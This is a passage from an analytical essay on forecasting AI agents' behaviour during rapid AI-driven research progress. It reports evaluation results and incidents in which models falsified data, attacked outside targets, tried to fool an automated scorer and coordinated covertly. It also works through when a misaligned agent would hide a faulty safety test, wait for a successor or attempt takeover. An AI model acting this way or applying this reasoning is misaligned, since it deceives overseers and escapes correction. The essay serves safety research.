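The condition for an explosion therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort cannot grow past a limit, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

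To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Computing power became far cheaper relative to salaries over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it that salaries fell as a share of their costs. Buyers behave this way when the cheaper input is a good substitute for the more expensive one. They estimated σ at 2.58.

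They next assumed that a useful experiment must be nearly as large as the company's biggest model, which grows every year. The relevant input is then the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than salaries, because models have grown faster than computing power has become cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, so they probably have no good substitute for them. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers can't make up for a lack of experiments at all.

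Both estimates are based on the same spending patterns. One treats research teams as buying hours of computing, which became cheaper, and the other treats them as buying experiments on leading models, which became more expensive. It isn't clear which assumption is correct.

Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu estimated spending on research computing from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is fragile too, because σ fell to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices in another way. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below their threshold of 1, although too close to 1 to tell the difference with any confidence.

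The main question is how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Such extrapolation helps companies that are short of chips, but Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't remove the computing bottleneck. If experiments can always be a thousand times smaller than the leading model, a company can run a thousand times as many. This raises the limit on its AI researchers' progress, but removing the limit would require them to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly find such improvements, and call the evidence on computing power mixed.

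### Software, chip technology and chip production

A shortage of chips matters less if AI also helps to supply them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* analyses three feedback loops, in which AI can improve AI software, improve chip technology, or help to produce more chips. An explosion might involve only the software loop, both software and chip technology (an "AI-technology explosion"), or all three loops (a "full-stack explosion").

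The software loop is the fastest, because a company can use an improved model in its research almost at once. Better chips have to be made in factories, and Chan and colleagues note that manufacturing and construction cycles usually last years. Ord expects that designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades.

However, returns to research effort may be higher for chips. Davidson estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022, although he and Eth say these figures may be too high. Hardware could therefore contribute a lot to an explosion that lasts several years, but little to one that ends within months, except through chips already on order.

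The situation of the agent with the faulty test would depend on which loop drives the explosion. A software explosion could produce a successor within months, on chips the company already owns, with little visible to outsiders. An explosion that depended on new factories would take longer and be much easier to notice, so regulators and rival companies would have more time to respond.

Training data could be an obstacle as well as chips. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. Companies have partly solved this problem in mathematics and coding, where a model can attempt problems and learn from whether its attempts work. The same method suits AI research, because an agent can change a training program and measure the result. It suits biology less well, because many biological experiments are slow and costly.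 An intelligence explosion could therefore produce AI that is extraordinarily good at AI research while its other abilities advance more slowly.

### How much of the research AI does now

The growth law describes a company whose AIs do all the research, and no company has reached that point. But AI R&D automation, the share of AI research and development that AI systems do with little human involvement, has risen quickly. At Anthropic, the company's AI model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. Its share was above 90 per cent by November 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

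Writing code is only one part of research, so Anthropic also rates whole tasks on a scale from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for full autonomy. AI reaches at least level 3 in more than 90 per cent of the company's research and development work. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. The share of work at level 4 rose from 1 per cent or less in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

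Pistillo and colleagues interpret the rise as companies increasingly handing important decisions, such as safety assessments, to AI. The level 4 figure doesn't show this, because people still approve the output at that level. They also describe decision-making as the least advanced part of the handover, with senior staff still setting overall direction and approving major training runs and releases.

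OpenAI measures the amount of AI work instead. In November 2026, its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. This ratio is weak evidence of how much faster research is going, because a day of AI effort may achieve more or less than a day of a researcher's time. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems can now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could complete tasks that take experts seconds. They also report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that OpenAI's experienced researchers can solve.

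Under Amdahl's law, work can be mostly automated and still speed up only modestly. Anthropic found that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Without those waits, and if nothing else slowed them down, the sessions would finish about five times as fast. Companies therefore have a growing incentive to remove people from the process, and the largest gains in speed may come from automating the last steps.

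METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has come closest to measuring acceleration directly. According to Pistillo and colleagues' summary, METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI used within the company has probably contributed. METR's assessment was the most extensive by any outside group so far, but the published version omits most of the decisive evidence. Well-specified tasks are also the ones at which AI improves most easily. Anthropic has said that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which implies that it had not yet done so.

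Sceptics can accept all these figures. Toner and colleagues describe observers who see AI research tools as a fairly ordinary advance, like the move from paper to spreadsheets or from machine code to modern programming languages. In the growth law, such a tool raises k, the productivity of research, once. Progress speeds up for a while, then slows again as ideas get harder to find. These observers would expect a very good tool to double the pace of progress once, so METR's estimate is consistent with their view.

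We could tell the two views apart if the pace kept rising with each new model by more than the growth in staff and computing power could explain. Companies have been expanding both, which makes the effect of AI hard to isolate. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They cite a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, for this. AI researchers are divided too, as Field, Douglas and Krueger found in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

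Current evidence strongly supports the claim that AI does much of the work in AI research and moderately supports the claim that this has made progress faster, but it provides very little information about whether the acceleration would sustain itself. Forecasters therefore can't infer the probability of an intelligence explosion directly from the automation figures.

### Generations per year, time to replacement and review

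Forecasting an agent's behaviour requires converting these estimates into three numbers: how long each generation lasts, how many generations occur in a year, and how much of the agents' work people can review.

Training time sets the first limit. A leading model's training run can take three months or more, so a company that trains every successor from scratch can't produce more than about four generations a year. More efficient training could shorten the runs. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which training becomes 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to build a more capable system. It could also keep improving the same model with shorter rounds of further training, though nobody knows how far this can go.

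In the explosion version of the concealment question, two years of progress fit into two weeks, which is 52 times today's pace. Chan and colleagues' estimate of r implies that progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half. If the growth law held exactly, it would reach 52 times today's pace only about seven weeks later, but a minimum generation time would interfere most during those weeks. The two-week scenario is therefore at the far end of what the published estimates support, and forecasters should also consider an explosion in which progress is ten times as fast as today and each generation lasts three months.

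People at the leading AI companies already review only a tiny share of their agents' work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from this that human safety reviewers see at most one transcript in a million on the company's most-used internal platform. At OpenAI, reports imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 coding transcripts are sent for review. These figures exclude the ordinary supervision that researchers give to agents working for them. Even so, people could not read everything the agents produce. For its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, and their output would take one full-time reader roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read.

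Companies can review the most important documents first, so people may check a far higher share of safety reports than of all transcripts. But suppose a fixed number of reviewers now check one safety report in ten, and the number of reports doubles whenever software does. After seven doublings, they can check only about one in 1,280. In the ten-doubling example, the first seven doublings take 84 months at a constant pace, 47 months if each takes 80 per cent as long as the last, and 33 months if each takes half as long as the last, down to a three-month minimum.

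The following values carry these limits into the concealment question. They remain invented, but each now has a stated reason behind it.

| Background | Time per generation | Generations per year | Safety reports checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | 2 years | 0.5 | 1 in 5 |
| Explosion, each successor trained from scratch | 3 months | 4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Explosion, existing model repeatedly updated | 2 weeks | 26 | 1 in 1,000 |

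With the 2 per cent weekly chance of discovery assumed earlier, the fault would have a 77 per cent chance of staying hidden through a three-month generation. That is much closer to the 96 per cent for a two-week generation than to the 12 per cent for a two-year one. Less thorough review would lower the weekly chance of discovery in both explosions, but it would matter more with three-month generations, where reviewers have 13 weeks to find the fault instead of two.

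## Forecasting behaviour from tests and trends in a static world

In a static world, testers can use the simplest kind of forecast, which is to run the model many times, count how often it misbehaves and assume the same rate in real use. AI companies already do this before releasing a model, and their results show that the method is useful but fails easily.

### From test runs to a forecast

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time, on 3 September 2026. To predict how Astra would behave inside the company, staff replayed 54,218 tasks that employees had earlier given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), they left each conversation unchanged up to the final turn, had Astra write a new final turn, and used another AI to imitate the software tools' responses. An automated monitor graded the result from 0 to 4. Grade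 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system.

Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 and none at grade 4, a rate of 0.063 per cent. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

Often the testers see no misbehaviour at all, which doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose they present the agent from the running example with a faulty safety test 3,000 times, and it reports the fault every time. If it conceals the fault with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is:

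(1 − p)^3000 ≈ e^(−3000p)

The chance of seeing no concealment in 3000 runs falls to 5 per cent when the rate of concealment, p, is about 3/3000, or 0.1 per cent. This is an instance of the rule of three, which puts the upper 95 per cent bound on the rate at about 3/n after n clean runs. The true rate could be higher, but a higher rate would produce at least one concealment in more than 95 per cent of such test series.

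If the agent then writes N reports in real use, the bound allows up to 3N/n concealments on average. After 3,000 clean runs, that is up to 1,000 in a million reports. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the testers can't establish this from 3,000 clean runs. They would need three million clean runs to lower the bound to one expected concealment in a million reports.

### What has to stay constant

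The calculation assumes that the model, its tasks, incentives and overseers, and the number of copies at work are the same in use as in the tests. Small differences can matter a great deal, as two outside tests of Astra illustrate.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent). When the instructions explained that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, that result puts the rate with the explanation below 0.015 per cent. The rate without the explanation, on an otherwise similar task, was more than eleven times that bound.

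The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond its assignment and attacked outside targets, including open-source software projects. When AISI made the instructions more explicit about staying off the internet, the rate fell about thirtyfold, to 2 of 500 runs.

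OpenAI had run a related test, planting extra targets that would let a model cheat on very hard hacking tasks. Astra never attacked them. OpenAI warned that this was limited evidence because the test covered only two kinds of target. AISI's result supports that warning, since Astra scored zero in OpenAI's test of overstepping but 12 per cent in AISI's.

A change in incentives or overseers can mislead a forecaster in the same way. An agent that conceals faults only when it expects nobody to check will pass every test in which someone appears to be checking. In the intelligence explosion described earlier, the five factors assumed to be constant all change at once.

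| Assumed constant | During the 3,000 tests | During an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One version of the agent | A new version every two weeks or three months |
| Tasks | Writing safety reports | Also approving the tests of its successor |
| Incentives | No replacement due | Replacement due within weeks or months |
| Overseers | People check one report in ten | People check one report in a thousand |
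| Copies | A few, working separately | Many more, possibly in contact |

Growth in the number of copies is the easiest of these changes to allow for, if the copies act independently. The bound of 3N/n depends only on the ratio of real runs to test runs, so a company that deploys a hundred times as many agents can keep the same bound by running a hundred times as many tests. Better AI may make testing cheap. More tests help little with the other changes unless the testers can reproduce the new conditions. The testers would also have to start again with each new model, possibly every two weeks.

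### Models that notice they are being tested

Even if the world stays the same, a test differs from real use when the model can tell that it is being tested. Leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and testers search it for remarks about being evaluated. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, given this awareness and a testing period of only three days.

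Astra suspected a test less often in the replayed Codex tasks. Its reasoning mentioned the possibility in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 per cent in the original work. When OpenAI showed an AI judge the real and replayed versions side by side, the judge mistook Astra's replay for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Replaying real work therefore seems a better basis for projection than an invented scenario, but it covers only situations that have already arisen. It can't show how an agent would handle approving its successor's safety tests if the agent has never done so.

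A forecaster could discard the runs in which the model suspected a test. If it suspected one in half of its 3,000 clean runs, 1,500 would remain and the bound would double to 0.2 per cent. This modest correction works only if the model puts every suspicion into words. OpenAI found that Astra can control the content of its chain of thought better than Sol could, and can do more without a chain of thought. Testers may therefore miss some runs in which the model suspects a test.

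A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better in order to pass, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake, so it isn't clear which way awareness distorts the results. In AISI's hacking simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the 12 per cent figure would overstate the danger. But AISI points to earlier security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then acted outside their assignment.

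On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff found that agents in one of its routine hacking evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. AISI had run the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of those actions, explains that AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them what uses were allowed.

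Most of the actions came from Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. These conditions are a good reason not to treat 10 in 122 as a general rate of misbehaviour. They also suggest that someone who knew the set-up could have made a better forecast than someone who knew only an average rate from other tests. But AISI described the episode as an alignment failure in a further investigation published on 23 October, so the set-up may not be the whole explanation.

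### When the copies are not independent

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a different weakness in forecasting behaviour from test runs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Their evidence included about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

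METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents came to share an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, so some of the finer counts are rough.

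Testing one isolated agent 3,000 times would have revealed little about this behaviour, because it depended on the agents finding each other. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1 per cent chance of starting an attack in a given week (invented figures). If they act independently, the forecast is one case a week on average. If any agent that starts an attack can recruit 700 others, there is a 37 per cent chance of no cases and a 63 per cent chance of about 700, so the average is over 400. A forecaster who still expects one case has the right single-agent rate but is wrong to multiply it by the number of agents.

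One of the investigators later published an account titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, so the tests before the attack evidently hadn't prepared even a specialist for what the agents did.

OpenAI has since looked for the same tendency on similar tasks. In a sample of Sol's runs, 43 per cent included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with under 4 per cent for Astra. Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2 per cent of runs. This is a large improvement, but at that rate 10,000 agents would still make about 20 attempts, and in July a single agent set up the main message board. During an intelligence explosion, a company would run far more agents, so it would need to test large groups of them together.

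### What changed between two successive models

A forecaster might accept all these limits and still assume that the next model will behave much like the present one. Comparing Sol and Astra is a way to check this assumption over a short period without an intelligence explosion. Sol was among the models OpenAI was running in the July incident, and Astra came out less than two months later.

| What the testers counted | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
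|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Working around a warning or barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks on planted targets in hacking tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels | Apollo | 36% | 0.17% |
| Mentions of a possible test in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Someone who used Sol's results to forecast Astra's would have predicted about twice as many serious flags as Astra received, and about 200 times as many falsified labels. (Apollo's figure for Sol comes from only 100 runs, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.) Such a forecast can also be too low. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's previous models did. No single adjustment to Sol's rates would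 have given the right answer on every test.

Astra was also much more capable. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that success on the easy problems in one set of realistic hacking challenges rose from 14 per cent for Sol to 63 per cent for Astra, and on the hard ones from 17 to 39 per cent. A more capable model can do more damage when it oversteps, even if it does so less often, so correctly forecasting how often a model will overstep is not enough to forecast the harm.

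The fall in serious flags from Sol to Astra depends on the monitor as well as the models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor, partly because its chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90 per cent of Sol's serious actions but only 45 per cent of Astra's (invented figures), the 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra would represent about 81 and 76 real cases, which is almost no improvement. Such a large drop in detection is unlikely for the most destructive actions, which OpenAI says a monitor could usually recognise without access to the reasoning. It is more plausible for subtle ones, such as leaving a result out of a report. Test awareness doesn't seem to explain the fall, because Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded every task in which either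 model mentioned a possible test.

Broad predictions were more reliable than predictions of exact rates. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported AISI's July announcement that every model it had tested on hacking tasks sometimes tried to cheat. Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests. AISI counts any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to reach the goal as cheating. A forecast that the next model would also sometimes cheat on hard hacking tasks would have been correct, but the frequency depended heavily on the test.

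These comparisons are evidence against the static assumption even at today's pace of progress. A model's test rates are useful for forecasting its own behaviour on similar work, for as long as it remains in service. Applying them to a successor is guesswork unless the forecaster knows what changed.

### Why a trend can break

A forecaster could instead assume that the rate keeps changing in the same way. The rate of serious flags fell by half from Sol to Astra. If it halved again with each new model, it would be about a thousandth of Astra's after ten more generations. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and even a longer series would face an objection that the economist Robert Lucas raised in 1976.

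While the US central bank was trying to hold inflation down, economists observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the relationship changed. Lucas argued that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model what drives people's decisions, because an observed pattern may not hold when its causes change.

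Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, applied the Lucas critique to AI. He once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, continued unchanged to the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil suggested that making better chips might become harder at the same rate as the minds designing them became more capable. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. The trend had come from engineers who thought at human speed. If the researchers ran on the improving computers, the 18-month doubling time would keep halving, as in Christiano's example. He didn't trust this as a precise estimate, but he concluded that faster researchers would make computing power grow faster than the old trend.

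The case for extrapolation rests on experiments in psychology. People predict more accurately when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's shopping in detail. Psychologists call an estimate from similar past cases the outside view, and an estimate from the details of the present case the inside view. Robin Hanson, the main advocate of the outside view in this debate, thinks it is far too easy to invent new mechanisms for the distant future. He wants theorists to show first that their concepts work on familiar cases, where others can check them.

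Hanson counted four past transitions to faster growth, which began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he inferred that another may be due within about a century, and that the economy might then double every week to a month. Someone can therefore reject detailed theories of an intelligence explosion and still expect the world to change enormously.

Yudkowsky objects that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different set of past cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and an online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky thinks the outside view works when the new case resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other, as this year's Christmas shopping does. He concedes to Hanson that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave a lot of room for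 error, and that his own model gave only vague, qualitative predictions.

Which side a forecaster should follow depends on how far ahead they are forecasting. Astra's replayed tasks closely match its next month of coding work, so they would probably predict that work better than an elaborate theory of its motives. People who expect AI to spread as earlier technologies did, as in *AI as Normal Technology*, can reasonably extrapolate for longer. Past rates are a weaker guide to a model ten generations into an intelligence explosion, because the processes that produced them would have changed.

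The fall from Sol to Astra has identifiable causes. OpenAI says it made changes throughout the model's training, from the initial data to the grading of its work, and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. After the Hugging Face attack, it tightened controls and wrote new tests. All of this took people time. METR's report appeared about six weeks after the attack ended. If a new model had arrived every two weeks, there would have been three successors before anyone could read the report. If AIs took over investigating and correcting failures, the rate of misbehaviour might fall faster than before, or the corrections might stop working without anyone noticing. The Lucas critique therefore gives a reason to doubt that the old trend would continue, but not a reason to expect more misbehaviour.

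### Whether anyone can predict a smarter system

Some writers doubt that any method can predict the behaviour of a much more intelligent system. In an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this the prediction problem. They consider it more basic than giving AI the right goals, because nobody can confirm a system's goals are right without predicting what it will do.

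Their main argument starts from the claim that no intelligent system can know with certainty what it will decide before it has thought it through. Suppose someone wrote a fairly simple program that could predict with certainty whether an AI would act safely. A sufficiently intelligent AI could run the program on itself and learn what it would decide before deliberating. They hold that this is impossible, and conclude that the program can't exist.

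An older argument by Alfonseca and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. No general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. An AI could be built to do harm if some other program stops and not otherwise, so no general procedure can determine whether every possible AI is safe. Sevilla and Burden replied that this does not rule out procedures for narrower classes of AI. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the reply and add that engineers make reliable calculators even though no general procedure can recognise every program that behaves like a calculator.

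They acknowledge that their own argument also has a limit. People often predict their own decisions with high probability, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The argument therefore rules out certainty but not probabilistic forecasts, and answering the concealment question requires only a probability.

One of their two further reasons for pessimism is a theorem from the study of control systems, which they interpret as requiring anything that reliably controls an AI to share its structure. The controller would then be about as complex as the AI and just as hard to predict. This requirement seems too demanding for a forecast of one kind of behaviour. A thermostat keeps a room warm by tracking only its temperature. Similarly, a forecaster who wants to know whether an agent will omit a faulty result doesn't have to predict everything else it will do.

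Their other reason, which is harder to answer, is that they want probabilistic predictions to come with provable margins of error when human survival is at stake. The rule of three provides such a margin if the test runs are a fair sample of real use. But testers can't sample the behaviour of a successor that doesn't exist yet, and one that recognises tests may behave differently in all of them than it would in real use. Forecasters can still give a probability in these cases, but its margin of error comes from their own judgement.

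## When an AI expects to be replaced soon: waiting, acting or cooperating

Forecasters can consider what a future model would gain from each of its options before anyone can test it. Suppose the agent with the faulty safety test has goals that differ from its developer's. It could wait by hiding the fault, working normally and leaving any bid for power to a later date or a later AI. It could act against the developer now, for example by copying itself to a computer outside the company. Or it could cooperate by reporting the fault and revealing its goals. Words such as "goals" and "prefers" are shorthand here for patterns in what the system chooses, and don't imply that it has feelings.

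### Waiting for a successor

Suppose that acting now would succeed with a probability of 2 per cent, and that the more capable successor could succeed with a probability of 40 per cent. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The successor's success is useful to the present agent only if the two share goals, which has a probability of q. If failure costs nothing, waiting is better when:

0.40 × q > 0.02, so q > 0.05

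The agent does better to wait if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that its successor will share its goals. If acting now had a 10 per cent chance of success, the threshold would rise to 25 per cent. The threshold is the agent's chance of success divided by its successor's, so it can make sense to wait for a much stronger successor even if it will probably have other goals.

This calculation leaves out the risk of discovery. If reviewers find the hidden fault first, the company can retrain the agent and change how it trains the successor. Multiplying the value of waiting by the probability of staying hidden raises the threshold. The table uses the 2 per cent weekly chance of discovery assumed earlier.

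| Successor arrives in | Chance of staying hidden | Threshold for q if acting now succeeds 2% of the time | Threshold for q if acting now succeeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (explosion) | 96% | 5.2% | 26% |
| Three months (explosion) | 77% | 6.5% | 33% |
| Two years (gradual change) | 12% | 41% | Waiting is never better |

All else equal, expecting to be replaced soon favours waiting. But an explosion could weaken oversight, which would make acting now more likely to succeed. If this raised the agent's own chance of success from 2 to about 16 per cent, the threshold in the two-week case would be 41 per cent, the same as under gradual change. If oversight weakened further, the explosion would favour acting.

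In a static world, the agent has no successor to wait for. It can still put off acting, since its chance of success stays the same from week to week, but if it is hiding something, waiting makes discovery more likely. After a year, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of still being undiscovered.

An AI that expects to be replaced soon can also have a reason to act. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), an agent earns a reward at every step and faces some probability that people will shut it down. If it confronts them, it takes a one-time loss of reward, then keeps earning the reward with no further risk of shutdown. In this model, an agent is misaligned if its reward includes no penalty for harming or disempowering people.

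This model can treat replacement like shutdown. An agent that cares only about the coming year gains nothing by escaping a replacement due in two years, but it gains 50 weeks of reward by escaping one due in two weeks. An agent that cares about the next thousand years gains about the same in either case. A forecaster therefore also needs to know how far into the future the agent cares about.

### Goal decay

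An agent might also have to wait through several generations before any AI could take over. One essay on takeover risk argues that such an agent would weigh how quickly its goals might be lost against how quickly the chance of success grows. Further training may change the goals by accident, or developers may change them on purpose with new safety methods. The company may also abandon the model because a rival's is better or the board has fired the chief executive. The essay suggests that these risks could lead AIs to attempt a takeover earlier than people expect, while they are still worse than humans at many mental tasks.

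Suppose the chance of success is 2 per cent now, 8 per cent after one generation, 24 per cent after two and 40 per cent from the third onwards. If certain success is worth 100, the value of waiting until a given generation is its percentage multiplied by the share of the original goals that survives until then.

| Generations waited | 90% of goals survive each generation | 50% survive | 20% survive |
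|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 29.2 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 26.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The best choice is to wait three generations if goals are durable, two if half of them survive each generation, and none if they decay quickly. If goals decay and abilities grow by the same amount per generation as before, an intelligence explosion shortens the wait but doesn't change the number of generations. Three generations take six years under gradual change, nine months if each lasts three months, and six weeks if each lasts two weeks.

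However, the risk of discovery grows the longer a plan must stay hidden. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent a week, a plan has an 89 per cent chance of staying hidden for six weeks, 45 per cent for nine months and 0.2 per cent for six years. A strategy of waiting that would almost certainly fail under gradual change could therefore work in an intelligence explosion.

The essay treats the weighing of decay against growth tentatively, because the weighing assumes a lot about how an AI reasons. One complication is that an AI may accept a series of small changes that add up to a large one. Halfway through, the remaining change looks small, and the half-changed AI may no longer object to it.

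### Carlsmith's conditions for scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examined when an AI still in training would benefit from this kind of waiting. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation and was trained with ordinary methods. The estimate is his own judgement and isn't based on test results.

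A schemer in his sense must know that it is in training and what the training rewards. It must also care about what happens after the episode, the period over which training pushes it to do well, and conclude that performing well now will later give it or other AIs more power. This conclusion is correct only if its goals survive training and then gain enough power to justify the effort.

Carlsmith doubts that an AI's goals would survive training as easily as some writers assume. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine continually adjusts the altruist's brain to make good brick-stacking more likely. The altruist plans to cooperate and keep the same values, but could easily end up obsessed with bricks. Training might similarly change the goals of an AI that performs well only to protect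 them.

Goals could also drift because there is no pressure to keep them fixed. An AI that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to make staples would behave identically while pretending to be aligned, so training could turn one into the other without affecting performance. If the paperclip AI foresaw this, it would have little reason to pretend.

Even if an AI's goals survive training, neither it nor a successor may ever gain the power to pursue them. In Carlsmith's example, GPT-6 can't escape from OpenAI but GPT-8 will be able to. GPT-6 can preserve its own goals by doing well in training, but this helps only if GPT-8 has similar ones. GPT-8's escape attempt must then succeed, happen soon enough for GPT-6 to care, and leave GPT-6's goals with a worthwhile share of power among many competing AIs.

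Carlsmith notes that an intelligence explosion makes the timing condition for scheming easier to meet. He describes a model that cares about the next six months but couldn't escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to scheme. If AI-run research made that year of progress in two months, the model could escape within the period it cares about, and the same goals could lead it to scheme.

The survival condition matters less if different AIs would coordinate. GPT-6 could leave a security hole for GPT-8 to use, expecting a share of power in return. But GPT-8 may not exist yet, and once it does, it can use the hole without sharing power. Yudkowsky has suggested that AIs could solve this by predicting each other's reasoning, so that GPT-6 would help only if it foresaw that GPT-8 would share power. Carlsmith takes coordination seriously but thinks Yudkowsky too readily assumes that AIs only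 somewhat better than humans would have these abilities.

He is more worried that no bargain will be necessary, because AIs that companies build in similar ways may end up with similar values. He expects GPT-6's values to be much closer to GPT-8's than to those of a given human. In the example above, if the agent values its successor's success a tenth as much as its own, the effect is the same as a 10 per cent chance that the two fully share goals. Partial similarity would therefore be enough to pass the 5 per cent threshold.

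### What a deal has to be worth

So far, the agent has lost nothing by failing and gained nothing by cooperating. Suppose instead that success is worth 100 points to the agent and that it loses 5 points if it fails, because the developer would retrain or delete it. The developer offers a reward worth 10 points if the agent reveals its goals. If the developer breaks this promise, the agent loses 5 points, because it has already revealed them. If the agent believes the developer will keep the promise with probability t, the deal has an expected value of 10t − 5(1 − t).

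| Choice | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| Act now with a 2% chance of success | −2.9 |
| Act now with a 10% chance of success | 5.5 |
| Wait two weeks, q = 10% | 4 |
| Wait two weeks, q = 25% | 10 |
| Accept the deal, 90% sure of payment | 8.5 |
| Accept the deal, 50% sure of payment | 2.5 |

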